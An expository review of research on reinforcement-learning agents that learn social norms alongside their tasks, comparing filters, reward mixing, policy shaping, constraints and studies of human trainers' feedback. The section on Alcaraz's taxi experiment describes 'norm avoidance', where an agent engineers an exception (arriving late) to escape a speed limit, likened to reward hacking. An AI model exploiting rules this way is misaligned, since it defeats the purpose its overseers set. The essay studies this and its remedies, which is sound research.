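The researchers interpret the high offence rate as a sign that agents don't learn well from feedback without its context. The ambiguous rule is a simpler explanation, and the experiment can't exclude it. A single score would have been a stronger comparison if it had included a large enough penalty for every violation, or had praised an action only if it was both effective and permissible.

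Unlike the STAR agents, the blended agents received only one signal and had no social filter to block actions outright. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the labels on the feedback or the filter prevented the offences. Another group could have received both labelled signals and added them together with fixed weights instead of using a filter. If that group had offended as often as the blended agents, it would show that the filter prevented the offences.

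### A program in place of a person

The proxy gave consistent feedback, which makes the four conditions easier to compare. The researchers argue that its imperfect policy didn't affect their results because they were mainly interested in permissibility. This argument is reasonable for the offence rates but less convincing for the row counts, since a different teacher could have helped some groups of agents more than others.

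A program can also apply the social codes far more easily than a person. To judge a placement under the global code, the teacher has to work out how it changed two agents' affinities, with different weights for different colours, before the next block lands. A program can do this without mistakes, but a person would probably miss some violations and object to some harmless placements, and might press the wrong button. The experiment shows what agents can do when a teacher supplies two separate signals, but it doesn't show that people would supply them.

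No one appears to have published a repetition with live people. Some later systems also learn what is forbidden separately from the task, but they don't fill this gap. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a "moral judge" that tells an agent which obligation it has violated and why. The paper notes that people's feedback may be inconsistent, and its planned first implementation uses automatic feedback. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a method that accepts judgements from either a person or a program, but it concerns safety rather than a team's norms.

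### Actions the filter never tries again

When a social filter lets through an unacceptable action, somebody objects and the model can improve. But if the filter blocks an acceptable action, the mistake can last unless feedback on similar actions happens to correct it. Language models in NormGym made a similar mistake when they wrongly inferred prohibitions.

Learning theorists call this situation *apple tasting*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a seller who looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to taste each one. Tasting is the only way to find out if an apple is bad, but a tasted apple can't be sold. A spam filter can have a similar problem if nobody looks at the messages it rejects. For STAR, performing an action corresponds to tasting the apple.

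A small error rate can do a lot of damage here. Suppose a customer presses "unacceptable" by accident on 2% of the occasions when the robot joins the line, and a single reproach is enough for the filter to block that action from then on. The probability that the robot still joins the line after 50 orders is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The robot would probably have stopped queueing by then. A model that needed several reproaches before blocking an action would be less fragile, but the robot would also offend more often before learning a real norm. The proxy gave consistent feedback, so the experiment couldn't show how STAR handles mistaken feedback like this.

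*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that learning is still possible with this kind of feedback. If a learner can master a family of rules in the easiest standard setting, where it sees the right answer after every guess, it can also master them when it sees the answer only after guessing "yes", even without making random choices. But the algorithm has to be designed for the restricted feedback, and in STAR a "yes" means performing an action that may turn out to be offensive.

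Another way to address the problem is to correct the robot when it wrongly leaves a block alone, as a program did in Tan and colleagues' experiments on ownership. A robot could also ask permission, although customers may find answering questions about every blocked action more annoying than the occasional offence.

Feedback on longer stretches of behaviour can lead to the same mistake. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator labels a whole segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe, and the agent has to work out which steps were at fault. With plenty of data, its estimate that a step is safe is:

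p = g / (g + b)

Here g is how often the step appears in safe segments, and b is how often it appears in unsafe ones. The agent treats the step as unsafe if p is below one half. Suppose the café robot says "excuse me" in three segments where it behaves well and in seven where it pushes in. Then p is 0.3, so the robot would learn not to say "excuse me".

The paper proves that these errors are always on the side of caution, and that they are guaranteed to disappear only when every segment is a single step. STAR's feedback is about one action at a time, which avoids the problem as long as each press is credited to the right action. The proof also assumes that the feedback covers every state. A filter makes this less likely to hold, because it keeps the agent away from whatever the filter has already rejected.

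### Does obeying a norm always cost something?

The researchers expected the parallel agents to clear fewer rows, because the other designs allowed unacceptable actions. There is a simple mathematical argument for this. Let J be the expected number of rows that a team clears with a given policy. The permissible policies are a subset of all policies, so:

highest J among permissible policies ≤ highest J among all policies

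If the task and the teammates' behaviour are fixed, restricting an agent to permissible policies can't raise the best performance it can achieve, because the restriction only removes policies, possibly including the best one. If the best policy is permissible, the best achievable performance stays the same.

The inequality applies to the best policies, though, and agents rarely find them. An agent that learns from only ten games might do better with fewer placements to consider, especially if the code ruled out bad ones. So the inequality doesn't prove that the gap between 281.38 and 1,118.6 rows was unavoidable, and some of it may be due to how the agents learned.

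The argument also changes when teammates react. Suppose pushing in gets the robot 10 points for its first order, but the staff then serve it so slowly that each of the next nine orders is worth only 2. It earns 28 points, while a robot that joins the line every time earns 60. The best policy is now the polite one, so following the norm loses the robot no points. The norm can even raise the robot's score if people respond to what the robot is able to do as well as to what it does. For example, the staff might let a robot use the back entrance only if they know it can't push in.

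Team Tetris did not include such reactions. An agent's own colour preferences helped to decide which of its moves the global and relative codes allowed, but nothing in the design made it retaliate when a teammate offended it. The result can be different with live people. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game where a pedestrian and a vehicle both want to cross first. An agent with norms built in scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy, and 43% more than pairs of people did. However, the researchers had derived those norms by comparing successful crossings with unsuccessful ones, so the norms were likely to improve the score, unlike a teammate's dislike of red next to blue.

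## Which other designs keep norms and task apart?

STAR applies norms by filtering the agent's actions. Other designs can instead alter the reward so that violations earn less. They can also change how the agent chooses among actions without altering the reward, as policy shaping does. Or they can treat norms as constraints, either by removing actions from the agent's options or by putting avoiding violations ahead of any reward.

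None of these designs has done best in every test. Mixing norms into the reward worked well in a task where good conduct only took longer, but failed in one where every kind act lost the agent points. The agents in the studies below learned norms from a comic strip, a script, another trained agent, hand-written rules or principles that researchers had drawn from recorded games, but never from a live teammate. These studies are therefore evidence about how an agent can use a norm signal, but not about whether people can provide one.

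### Manners from a comic strip

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) compared applying the norm in the reward with applying it in the choice of action. The norm signal came from GG, a classifier trained in earlier research on the children's comic *Goofus & Gallant*. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the comic's examples are already labeled. GG takes a sentence describing an action and outputs L₊, its confidence that the action is *normative* (in line with what society expects), and L₋, its confidence that the action is not.

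The researchers tried three ways of using these numbers:

GG-pos: reward = R × L₊

GG-mix: reward = R × (L₊ − L₋)

GG-shaped: new score of an action = old score × (L₊ − L₋)

R is the task's own reward for the step. GG-pos and GG-mix change the reward the agent receives. GG-shaped leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts the raw scores the agent's neural network gives the available actions, just before the agent turns those scores into probabilities.

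The agents acted in three small text worlds by choosing commands from a list:

| World | Task | What good conduct costs |
|---|---|---|
| Playground World | Get ready for a match and join the team meeting | Nothing, since helping teammates is an optional extra |
| Superhero World | Stop a bank robbery | A longer route, since beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker |
| Clerk World | Find and stamp forms in a post office | Each time the agent helps somebody, one of the forms may stop earning a reward |

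The wording of an action affects GG's output, so the researchers had 50 online workers describe the actions and kept three descriptions of each. The program picked one of the three at random whenever the agent acted. The results are averages over five training runs.

In Playground World and Superhero World, every agent eventually earned the maximum task reward, including an ordinary agent with no norm signal, but they earned it in different ways. In Superhero World, the ordinary agent preferred the violent shortcut, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route. GG-shaped took it more often than not, but inconsistently.

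In Clerk World, the order was reversed. GG-pos and GG-mix learned to help almost nobody. GG-shaped helped far more than any other agent, but earned only about 40% of the best task score.

One possible reason for the reversal is that helping a customer earns no task reward, so R is 0, and multiplying it by any classifier rating still gives 0. If the program followed the formulas exactly, GG-pos and GG-mix could not reward help. This can't be the whole explanation, because GG-pos took normative actions about 40% of the time in Playground World, where optional normative actions also earned no task reward. GG-shaped can promote an unrewarded action because it changes the action's score directly.

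The same directness probably hurt GG-shaped in Superhero World. GG misjudged some of the descriptions, so an action could move up or down the ranking depending on which description the program picked. An agent that learns from a mixed reward averages over many of these judgements before its behaviour changes, but bad wording can still affect it. When Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix on one set of descriptions at a time, two sets led to mostly peaceful behaviour and the third to a mixture of peaceful and violent actions.

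The GG-shaped formula also has a mathematical problem, because it multiplies raw scores by L₊ − L₋, and raw scores can be negative. The original form of policy shaping multiplies probabilities, which are never negative. Suppose L₊ − L₋ is −0.5 for pushing into the café line, and 1 for joining the line or waiting by the window. If the raw scores for the three actions are 2, 1 and −1, GG-shaped lowers the probability of pushing in from 71% to 11%. If the scores are −1, −2 and −4, the starting probabilities are the same, because only the differences between scores matter, but GG-shaped raises the probability of pushing in from 71% to 91%. Adding L₊ − L₋ to each score would avoid this, because it has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities by positive numbers.

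### What the classifier thought of walking

GG also classified actions in these worlds poorly. On average, it scored "annoy teammates" 0.345 for normative and 0.218 for not normative, a wider margin than for aiding somebody in the post office (0.360 and 0.250). It scored shooting the robbers as more normative than not, too.

GG's rating of walking may matter more, because a clerk has to walk around to find forms and GG rated going north, south, east and west as more non-normative than normative. The researchers measured good conduct in Clerk World as the share of normative actions among all normative and task actions, and they counted walking as a task action. The GG-shaped agent may therefore have scored well on conduct, and badly on forms, partly because the classifier discouraged it from moving.

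Clerk World doesn't test obedience to a prohibition, either. A clerk who stamps forms all day without helping anyone is less kind than one who stops to help, but none of the available actions is obviously unacceptable. Because the environment is designed so that optional kindness lowers the score, the 60% loss doesn't show how much agents usually lose by staying within the norms.

Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that policy shaping is well suited to combining a task with a separate norm signal. Their results support the narrower claim that shaping can make an agent do things the task doesn't reward, but also carries the classifier's mistakes directly into the agent's behaviour.

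### Asking which run was better

GG-mix leaves the balance between norm and task to the scale of a classifier's output. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, describe an agent that learns the balance by asking questions. It still adds everything up into one reward, but it stores the parts separately and can change their weights. It works as follows:

1. The agent studies demonstrations of norm-following behaviour and learns a reward function that would explain them. If there are several demonstrators, it learns one function for each.
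2. It puts the task's own reward and the learned rewards into a list, r, and gives each a weight. The total reward is the weighted sum, w·r.
3. It does not commit to one set of weights. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and trains on their average.
4. From time to time, it presents two of its recent runs and asks which is better. It looks for a pair whose comparison will rule out as many weights as possible.
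5. It updates the distribution and continues training.

The update assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher weighted sum, but not always:

P(run 1 preferred | w) = exp(w·r₁) / (exp(w·r₁) + exp(w·r₂))

Suppose the café robot assigns equal probability to two sets of weights for effectiveness and manners, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Somebody compares a run in which it pushed in, with rewards of (2, 0), with one in which it queued, with rewards of (1, 2), and prefers the second. That answer has a probability of 0.33 under the first set of weights and 0.85 under the second, so the probability of the manners-heavy weights rises from 0.5 to 0.72. A second such answer would raise it to 0.87.

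In the main experiment, called Emergency, an agent shares a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The task reward is 0.1 for each step spent at the extinguisher, and the norm is to help the people. A program that had learned to save as many people as possible supplied 50 demonstrations, and a script answered the agent's 25 questions. The script always chose the run that saved more people and used the fire only to break ties.

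The script's rule is lexicographic, which a weighted sum can't always represent. A weighted sum can come close here because a run lasts at most 75 steps and the extinguisher can earn at most 7.5 points. After ten questions, the agent was saving everybody but spending less time on the fire. After 25, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher.

Peschl and colleagues compared the MORAL agent with one that learned a single reward model from 1,000 comparisons of the same kind. The single-model agent saved nearly as many people (5.62) but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. The researchers suggest that its model lost what it had learned about the fire as it learned to save people. This is some evidence for storing the rewards separately, but the single-model agent lacked the task reward and demonstrations that the MORAL agent had, and the extra comparisons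 were meant to make up for this. Giving both agents the same information would have been a cleaner test.

In a larger task, the agent delivered packages on a grid that also contained people to help, tiles to clean and vases to avoid. One program demonstrated helping people and another demonstrated cleaning, and both tried not to break vases. The task reward didn't account for vases, so agents that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases.

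The researchers then removed the task reward and had a script prefer whichever run broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both learned rewards favoured intact vases, and their weights could not be negative, so no mixture of the two could favour breaking them. This protects a shared norm from a malicious adviser, but it would also prevent a sensible adviser from correcting an outdated norm that all the demonstrators had followed.

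Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that people answer less consistently than a script. When they replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the intended balance.

### Obligations from a supermarket

An agent can also learn what is allowed before it starts learning the task. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that watches others who obey the norms and draws cautious conclusions about each state:

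- If everyone it has seen there took the same action, that action is obligatory.
- If they took different actions, each of those actions is permitted.
- An action that nobody took is forbidden.

The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning, but only to choose among permitted actions. If an action is obligatory, the agent must take it.

The researchers tested this in a simulated supermarket. The agent used 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket to find an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions where it might face a decision. It then reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training and broke no norms. An agent without these constraints took about 1,500 attempts to become similarly reliable.

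The demonstrator was another reinforcement-learning agent, which had learned good conduct by losing 50 points for each violation. Hand-written monitors detected violations such as shoplifting, taking another shopper's cart or standing too close to somebody. The method therefore prevented violations by the second agent but still let the first commit them while it learned. In the full shopping task, an agent learning from scratch could commit more than 50 violations in a single early attempt. People who already know the norms could give demonstrations without first committing these violations.

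The speed is less impressive because the demonstrations also show how to do the task. The demonstrator walked towards the baskets because it had to fetch one, so many of the learner's "obligations" are just directions for doing the task. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an apparent obligation may only be the best action. Alcaraz (2026) makes the same objection in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, with the example that taking the elevator to the tenth floor doesn't mean the stairs are forbidden.

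The agent learns norms and task in separate stages, but the demonstrations mix the two. A café robot that had only seen customers pass to the left of a plant would conclude that passing to the right was forbidden. One customer who went right would correct the mistake, but one who jumped the queue would also teach the robot that jumping the queue is allowed, so the method depends on every demonstrator obeying the norms.

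A second algorithm looks for more general rules. It compares complete shopping trips, finds places that all of them passed through, and records what had changed between one such place and the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point hold a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. The algorithm can't distinguish norms, such as paying before leaving, from steps that may just be convenient, such as holding a basket. But these rules no longer refer to exact positions, so an agent might be able to use them in another shop, and could also cite them to explain its behaviour.

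The simpler rules can't guide the agent in unfamiliar situations. If another shopper bumped the agent into a spot no demonstrator had visited, the rules would forbid every action there. Scheutz and Little's simulation avoided this problem because every action had a predictable result.

### Violations first, reward second

Alcaraz describes an agent that can always choose an action, even when every option is bad. Building on research by Neufeld, he gives the agent two estimates for each action: Q_R, the expected total reward, and Q_V, the expected number of violations. The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one among them with the highest expected reward.

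In his example, a self-driving taxi in a city has a passenger waiting at the roadside and a parking space nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. No reward for stopping could change that, so the designer doesn't need to find a large enough penalty. If all four actions had led to violations, the taxi would have picked from those with the fewest, whereas STAR's filter would have rejected them all. Since Q_V includes later violations, the agent can also avoid a step that looks harmless but would force a violation later.

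The norm signal came from hand-written rules representing two interested parties, the taxi company and the police. During training, a program used these rules to decide whether a norm applied. For instance, the company's rules excuse a taxi that stops on the road, but the police rules cancel the excuse if there is a parking space nearby. This is a useful way to represent exceptions if someone has written rules for all of them.

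Alcaraz also explains why multiplying the reward by zero after a violation is unsafe. If the reward was negative, the violation raises it to zero, and a second violation makes no difference. The problem would be worse for GG-mix, because multiplying a negative reward by a negative rating gives a positive one. The conditional score for the café robot, which is its effectiveness if the action is permissible and 0 otherwise, works only if effectiveness is never negative.

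### Arranging for a norm not to apply

In one version of Alcaraz's taxi experiment, time without a passenger was not penalized. The agent learned to wait until evening before picking anyone up. Under the rules, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were exempt from the speed limit. The agent could then drive fast, and it earned the highest possible reward with no recorded violations.

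Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, where the agent follows the rules as written but defeats their purpose by bringing about an exception. He compares it to people who adopted dogs during COVID-19 lockdowns so that they would be allowed outside. It resembles *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, but the taxi does deliver its passenger and exploits the norm instead.

The café could run into the same problem if it let robots carrying hot soup go to the front. A robot sent only to collect a coffee might pick up a bowl of soup that nobody had ordered. A filter like STAR's, which checks one action at a time, would probably allow this, because picking up soup is permissible and so is going to the front with it. A customer who realised why the robot had picked up the soup could press "unacceptable", but the robot might then learn that carrying soup is wrong.

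Alcaraz's remedy is to track who caused the exception. Let Q_D(s, a) be 0 if the agent expects the norm to stay in force after action a, and −1 if it expects an exception to suspend it. The agent is responsible for the exception if it had a better alternative, x:

Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a)

The agent then remembers that it was responsible. When it chooses actions, it first minimises violations, then minimises behaviour excused only by an exception it created, and only then considers reward. Fuller versions also consider which goals the agent can reach and whether a fully compliant route exists. In the fullest version, an exception does not count against the agent if it arose while the agent was properly pursuing another goal. For example, a tram that waits at a busy stop to pick up more people may become late for a good reason.

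Alcaraz tested these rules on six problems of a few states each. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one. The simplest remedy succeeded in four, a version that accounted for goals and compliant routes in five, and the fullest version in all six. He built the problems around the same distinctions as the definition, so the results mainly confirm that the remedies work as designed. The fuller versions also need someone to specify which states count as goals.

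### When norms raise the score

Good conduct can gain points in the crossing game that Yang and colleagues studied, whereas it loses points in the taxi example and in Clerk World. A pedestrian and a driver start with 50 points each and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gets another 50. If they collide, the driver ends with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

Ignoring the cost of changing speed, a driver who races for the crossing and collides with probability p can expect:

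100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p

Giving way is worth 50 points, so racing scores more on average only if the risk of a collision is below 25%. For the pedestrian, the limit is 20%. A norm that settles who goes first can therefore raise both players' scores.

The live players in the study met agents that imitated a language model. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one agent on the task alone and another with added norm terms. The second agent's reward for each step was:

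r = r_task + 0.01 × ΔW/100 − 0.01 × max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.02 × |S − 90|/90

ΔW is the change in the two players' combined expected score. E is the accumulated uncertainty about how the encounter will end, so the agent loses reward if it leaves the other player unsure for too long. S is the sum of two angles, one for each player, where 0° means caring only about oneself and 90° means caring only about the other. A sum of 90° usually means that one player goes ahead while the other gives way. The threshold of 5.27 comes from the recorded games between people.

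The estimated collision probability settled at about 0.15 for the task-only agent and 0.05 for the agent with norm terms. The two then played in a tournament with eight other programs. The agent with norm terms had the highest average individual score and the highest combined score with its partners. The task-only agent also scored fairly well individually, but its combined score was notably lower, so its partners took much of the loss.

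The two rewards that Yang and colleagues compared differed in their shared part as well as in the norm terms, although they present the comparison as isolating the effect of the norms. The agent with norm terms had twice the weight on collision risk (0.030 rather than 0.015) and a smaller reward for moving forward, which may explain some of its caution. One norm term also directly rewards the players' combined gains, so a higher combined score is partly what the agent was trained to produce.

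Its higher score for itself is more surprising, because the task-only agent was the one that concentrated on its own score. The task-only agent could have made the same moves against the same partners and earned the same points, but it didn't learn to. The result is therefore consistent with the argument that restricting an agent can't improve the best performance it can achieve. The extra terms, perhaps together with the heavier collision penalty, led the other agent to a better policy than it would probably have found by pursuing its own score.

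The results from Clerk World and the crossing game are compatible because the two tasks have different incentives. A clerk who helps a customer loses the reward for a form and the customer does nothing in return, while a driver who gives way avoids a crash that would be far worse for both players than losing a place in the order. The successful agent at the crossing had its norms in the reward, as did the agents that helped almost nobody in Clerk World, so where the norm enters the design doesn't explain the difference in results.

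Team Tetris is closer to Clerk World, because a teammate's dislike of certain colours doesn't affect the score. In such tasks, somebody has to decide how much effectiveness to give up. With MORAL, a person could say how many stamped forms a customer's question is worth, whereas with GG-shaped, the strength of the classifier's ratings determines this.

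## Do people keep the two kinds of feedback apart when they teach?

Separate buttons for speed and manners help the café robot only if customers use them for different things. A customer annoyed by a long wait might press "unacceptable" even if the robot was polite, and one who enjoys quick service might forgive it for pushing in. The STAR agents were taught by a program, which couldn't confuse the two kinds of feedback in these ways.

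In the studies below, live trainers used a single reward signal to judge, encourage and direct an agent, and some gave opposite feedback on the same behaviour. None of these studies gave live trainers separate channels for effectiveness and norms. Two experiments came closest. In one, people used a single slider to teach virtual dogs a goal and a boundary. In the other, people rated agents' warmth and competence on separate scales but did not teach them.

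### What people do with a reward signal

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The trainers dragged the mouse up or down to send a number between −1 and 1, and they could click on an object to make the message about it. The instructions described every message as feedback and said that trainers could not tell Sophie what to do.

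Even so, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was on the shelf, which Thomaz and colleagues interpret as a hint to use it next. Sophie's algorithm had no way to represent a hint, so it treated the message as an ordinary reward for whatever Sophie had just done.

On average, 69.8% of the trainers' rewards were positive, and most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before the robot, Sophie, was doing well. They may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or they may have given up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

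A trainer who praises out of kindness mislabels wrong actions more often than right ones. Suppose she calls a right action "right" 95% of the time, but also calls a wrong action "right" 40% of the time. If half of the actions are right, 77.5% of her labels are correct, and policy shaping would treat both labels as 77.5% reliable. But by Bayes' rule, her "right" raises the probability that an action was right from 50% to only 70%, while her "wrong" lowers it to about 8%. The agent would therefore trust her praise too much and her criticism too little, and if her feedback were about norms, it would be slow to learn that it had offended someone.

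The messages about objects were in effect a second channel, but they had no special effect on Sophie's learning. Many trainers tried them early on, noticed that they "did not seem to be working" and stopped. The same could happen if the STAR experiment were repeated with live teachers, because its design keeps the same buttons even in conditions where one kind has no effect. Unlike a program, a person may stop pressing a button that does nothing, so keeping the buttons the same wouldn't guarantee that people teach the same way in every condition.

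Knox and colleagues found the same preference for praise when students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. They also tested whether people give different feedback when they know they are teaching. Twenty-seven students knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. The data favoured "no difference" by more than four to one. This is encouraging for the café, where customers would react to the robot without thinking of themselves as its teachers.

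In a second experiment, some agents deliberately chose worse placements when their trainers gave feedback less often. Knox and colleagues conclude that such misbehaviour attracts more feedback, but their evidence is weak. The difference in feedback frequency wasn't significant across all the trainers. It came close (p < 0.1) only when they compared 10 successful trainers of these agents with 16 successful trainers of ordinary ones, and selecting people by their results can distort a comparison. The agents that always chose the placement they predicted was best also learned to play better, so extra feedback, if there was any, didn't help.

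### Rewards as messages

Hints and encouragement make more sense if people think of a reward as a message. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea against the more traditional one that rewards are incentives. A teacher who uses rewards as incentives expects the learner to collect as much reward as it can, while one who uses them as messages expects the learner to work out what she wants.

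The two ideas often predict the same feedback, so the researchers needed a task in which feedback that works well as a message works badly as an incentive. They used a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid. The dog had to walk up a path on the left, turn right along the top and enter a house in the corner, without stepping on the four garden tiles.

Suppose the teacher gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four steps to the house are worth about 3.4. The dog could instead walk three steps along the path, cut back through the garden and start again. Each lap has three correct steps on the path, two wrong steps in the garden and one correct step out of it. Repeating this lap forever is worth about 4.1, so a dog that wants rewards never goes home, while a dog that reads the feedback as messages learns the correct route.

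In the first experiment, 39 people judged single moves by 24 dogs, which together covered every possible move. They rated each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that created at least one loop a reward-seeking dog would exploit. For loops through the garden, this count relied on the participants' own opinions about which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would like. The lap described above earned an average of +1.20, on a scale where each step could earn at most 1.

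Ho and colleagues tested whether people would remove the loops once they saw a dog exploiting them. They had 180 people train dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Some dogs maximised reward, while others treated each reward as evidence of the route the teacher wanted. After ten rounds, people could teach the whole task only to the dogs that treated rewards as evidence. The reward-maximising dogs collected rewards on the path without entering the house, yet their teachers didn't reduce those rewards.

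All the dogs learned to stay on the path about equally well. The dogs that misinterpreted the feedback therefore mostly learned the boundary but not the goal, probably because staying on the path was itself a good way to collect praise. An agent that makes the same mistake in a café might learn to be polite without learning to bring the coffee.

The first experiment also showed that people who use the same slider can be answering different questions. Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by their patterns of feedback and found two large groups:

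| Group | People | What they rewarded | Feedback on walking backwards along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action signalling | 15 | Correct steps | Punishment |
| State training | 16 | Steps onto permissible tiles | Reward |

The other eight people fell into smaller groups. Walking backwards along the path, like waiting by the café window, breaks no rule but doesn't help the task. If an agent pooled the feedback from the two large groups, it would get nearly equal numbers of rewards and punishments for walking backwards, and it couldn't tell why from those numbers.

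Most of the 16 people who rewarded permissible tiles had understood the task, since 11 mentioned the house when the researchers asked them to describe the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that dogs recognise types of tile. Whatever the reason, the result is a good argument for labelled channels, but it doesn't show that the same people would have used two sliders correctly. An owner's rule that a dog must stay out of a garden is also simpler than most social norms.

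Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys a clear message. If customers think this way, they may reproach an agent only mildly for a serious offence. A design that subtracts the strength of the reproach from a score might then subtract too little to outweigh the benefit of pushing in, so a yes-or-no social channel suits this feedback better.

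### Instructing after mistakes

When people can either instruct or evaluate a robot, most do both. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot used both methods, depending on how expert it seemed and how well it was learning. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Each time the robot proposed an action, they could either evaluate it or tell the robot what to do. Of the participants, 89.5% used both methods, and they adjusted their choice to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reports that the choice also depends on how much people have come to trust the robot.

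*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that when people had to choose between correcting a robot's action and judging it good or bad, they more often corrected after an error and judged after a success. They also spent more time teaching a robot that made errors, and gave it more detailed feedback about shorter stretches of its behaviour.

A norm learner that counts only good-or-bad judgements would therefore lose many examples of violations. Suppose the café robot breaks a norm in 30 of 100 orders. Customers instruct it after 80% of the violations and evaluate it after the other 20%. When it behaves well, they evaluate it 80% of the time and instruct it 20% of the time. The robot then receives 6 reproaches and 56 approvals, so fewer than 10% of its evaluations are negative, although it broke a norm in 30% of its orders.

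The robot could treat each instruction as a sign that its action was wrong, but it would still have to guess whether the action was inappropriate or ineffective. "Go to the end of the line" could mean that pushing in is rude, or that the front counter has closed. Instructions can therefore mix up norms and effectiveness, just as a single pair of buttons does. The healthcare study couldn't test how people handle this ambiguity because its participants taught appropriate behaviour throughout.

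Hsiung and colleagues used simulated teachers that switched between instruction and evaluation at random, and suggested that people might teach the same agent faster because people switch for a reason. An agent that took into account that people usually instruct after errors could learn from the kind of feedback as well as its content.

### Does one judgement colour the other?

Even when a customer has two buttons, her opinion of the robot's manners might influence how she rates its speed. Psychologists call it a *halo effect* when a judgement about one quality changes a judgement about another.

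In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked people who had played a game with an artificial agent to judge its warmth and competence. *Warmth* is roughly how well somebody's intentions fit with one's own interests, and *competence* is how effectively they act on those intentions. These are impressions of the agent as a whole, so they only loosely match feedback on whether a particular action was permissible or effective.

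In the original version of the game, called Coins, two players of different colours pick up coloured coins. Whoever takes a coin gains 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that other player loses 2 points. The researchers trained selfish agents, which maximised only their own points, and prosocial agents, which also took their partner's points into account. They made some agents of each type clumsy by overriding each chosen action with probability one half.

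After each round, the players rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner had been. They rated the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents more competent than the clumsy ones. McKee and colleagues used these ratings to predict which agents people preferred. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means a higher rating made people more likely to prefer an agent, and a ratio below 1 means it made them less likely to.

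| Study | People | Measure of preference | Odds ratio for warmth | Odds ratio for competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Which of two agents they preferred | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 99 | The same, in a version with no negative scores | 2.63 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 301 | Whether to play again with the agent or alone | 2.1 | No significant effect |

In all three studies, the two ratings together predicted people's preferences better than the number of points they had scored. A team that assessed its agents only by points would therefore miss much of what people like or dislike about them.

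McKee and colleagues had not expected competence to count against an agent, and they do not settle on an explanation. One possibility is that skill makes a selfish partner more harmful. A player loses 10 more points when a steady selfish agent takes ten of their coins than when a clumsy one takes five. In the first two studies, people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one.

The ratings of warmth and competence had opposite effects on preference in those studies, so people must have kept them at least partly separate. This is evidence against a very strong halo effect, but a weaker one is still possible. A direct test would compare the competence ratings of a kind and a selfish agent that played equally well. The prosocial agents in Coins collected fewer coins during training, so if people had rated them as less competent, those ratings might have been accurate. People also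 gave these ratings after a whole one-minute round, whereas a teacher has to judge each action while the next is under way.

More recent evidence suggests that how competent an agent appears can also affect how people judge its conduct. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants learned whether they had been selected as the best player, then rated an AI manager. The researchers varied how competent the manager appeared. This affected ratings of both fairness and competence among participants who were not selected, but only ratings of leadership among those who were.

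The effects were small, explaining about 1% to 2% of the variation in each rating. They may not be a bias, because people can reasonably think a competent manager's decision is more likely to be fair. But a bad result also lowered ratings of fairness, competence and trust together. Similarly, a café customer who loses her place to the robot might call it both rude and useless, even if it was very efficient.

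The two judgements could also move in opposite directions. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of students working with an AI teammate, cites recent evidence that people commonly see such teammates as competent but lacking in warmth. It raises the possibility that a supportive teammate would gain social acceptance but get less credit for competence. If that happened in the café, a considerate robot would get worse feedback on its effectiveness than it deserved.

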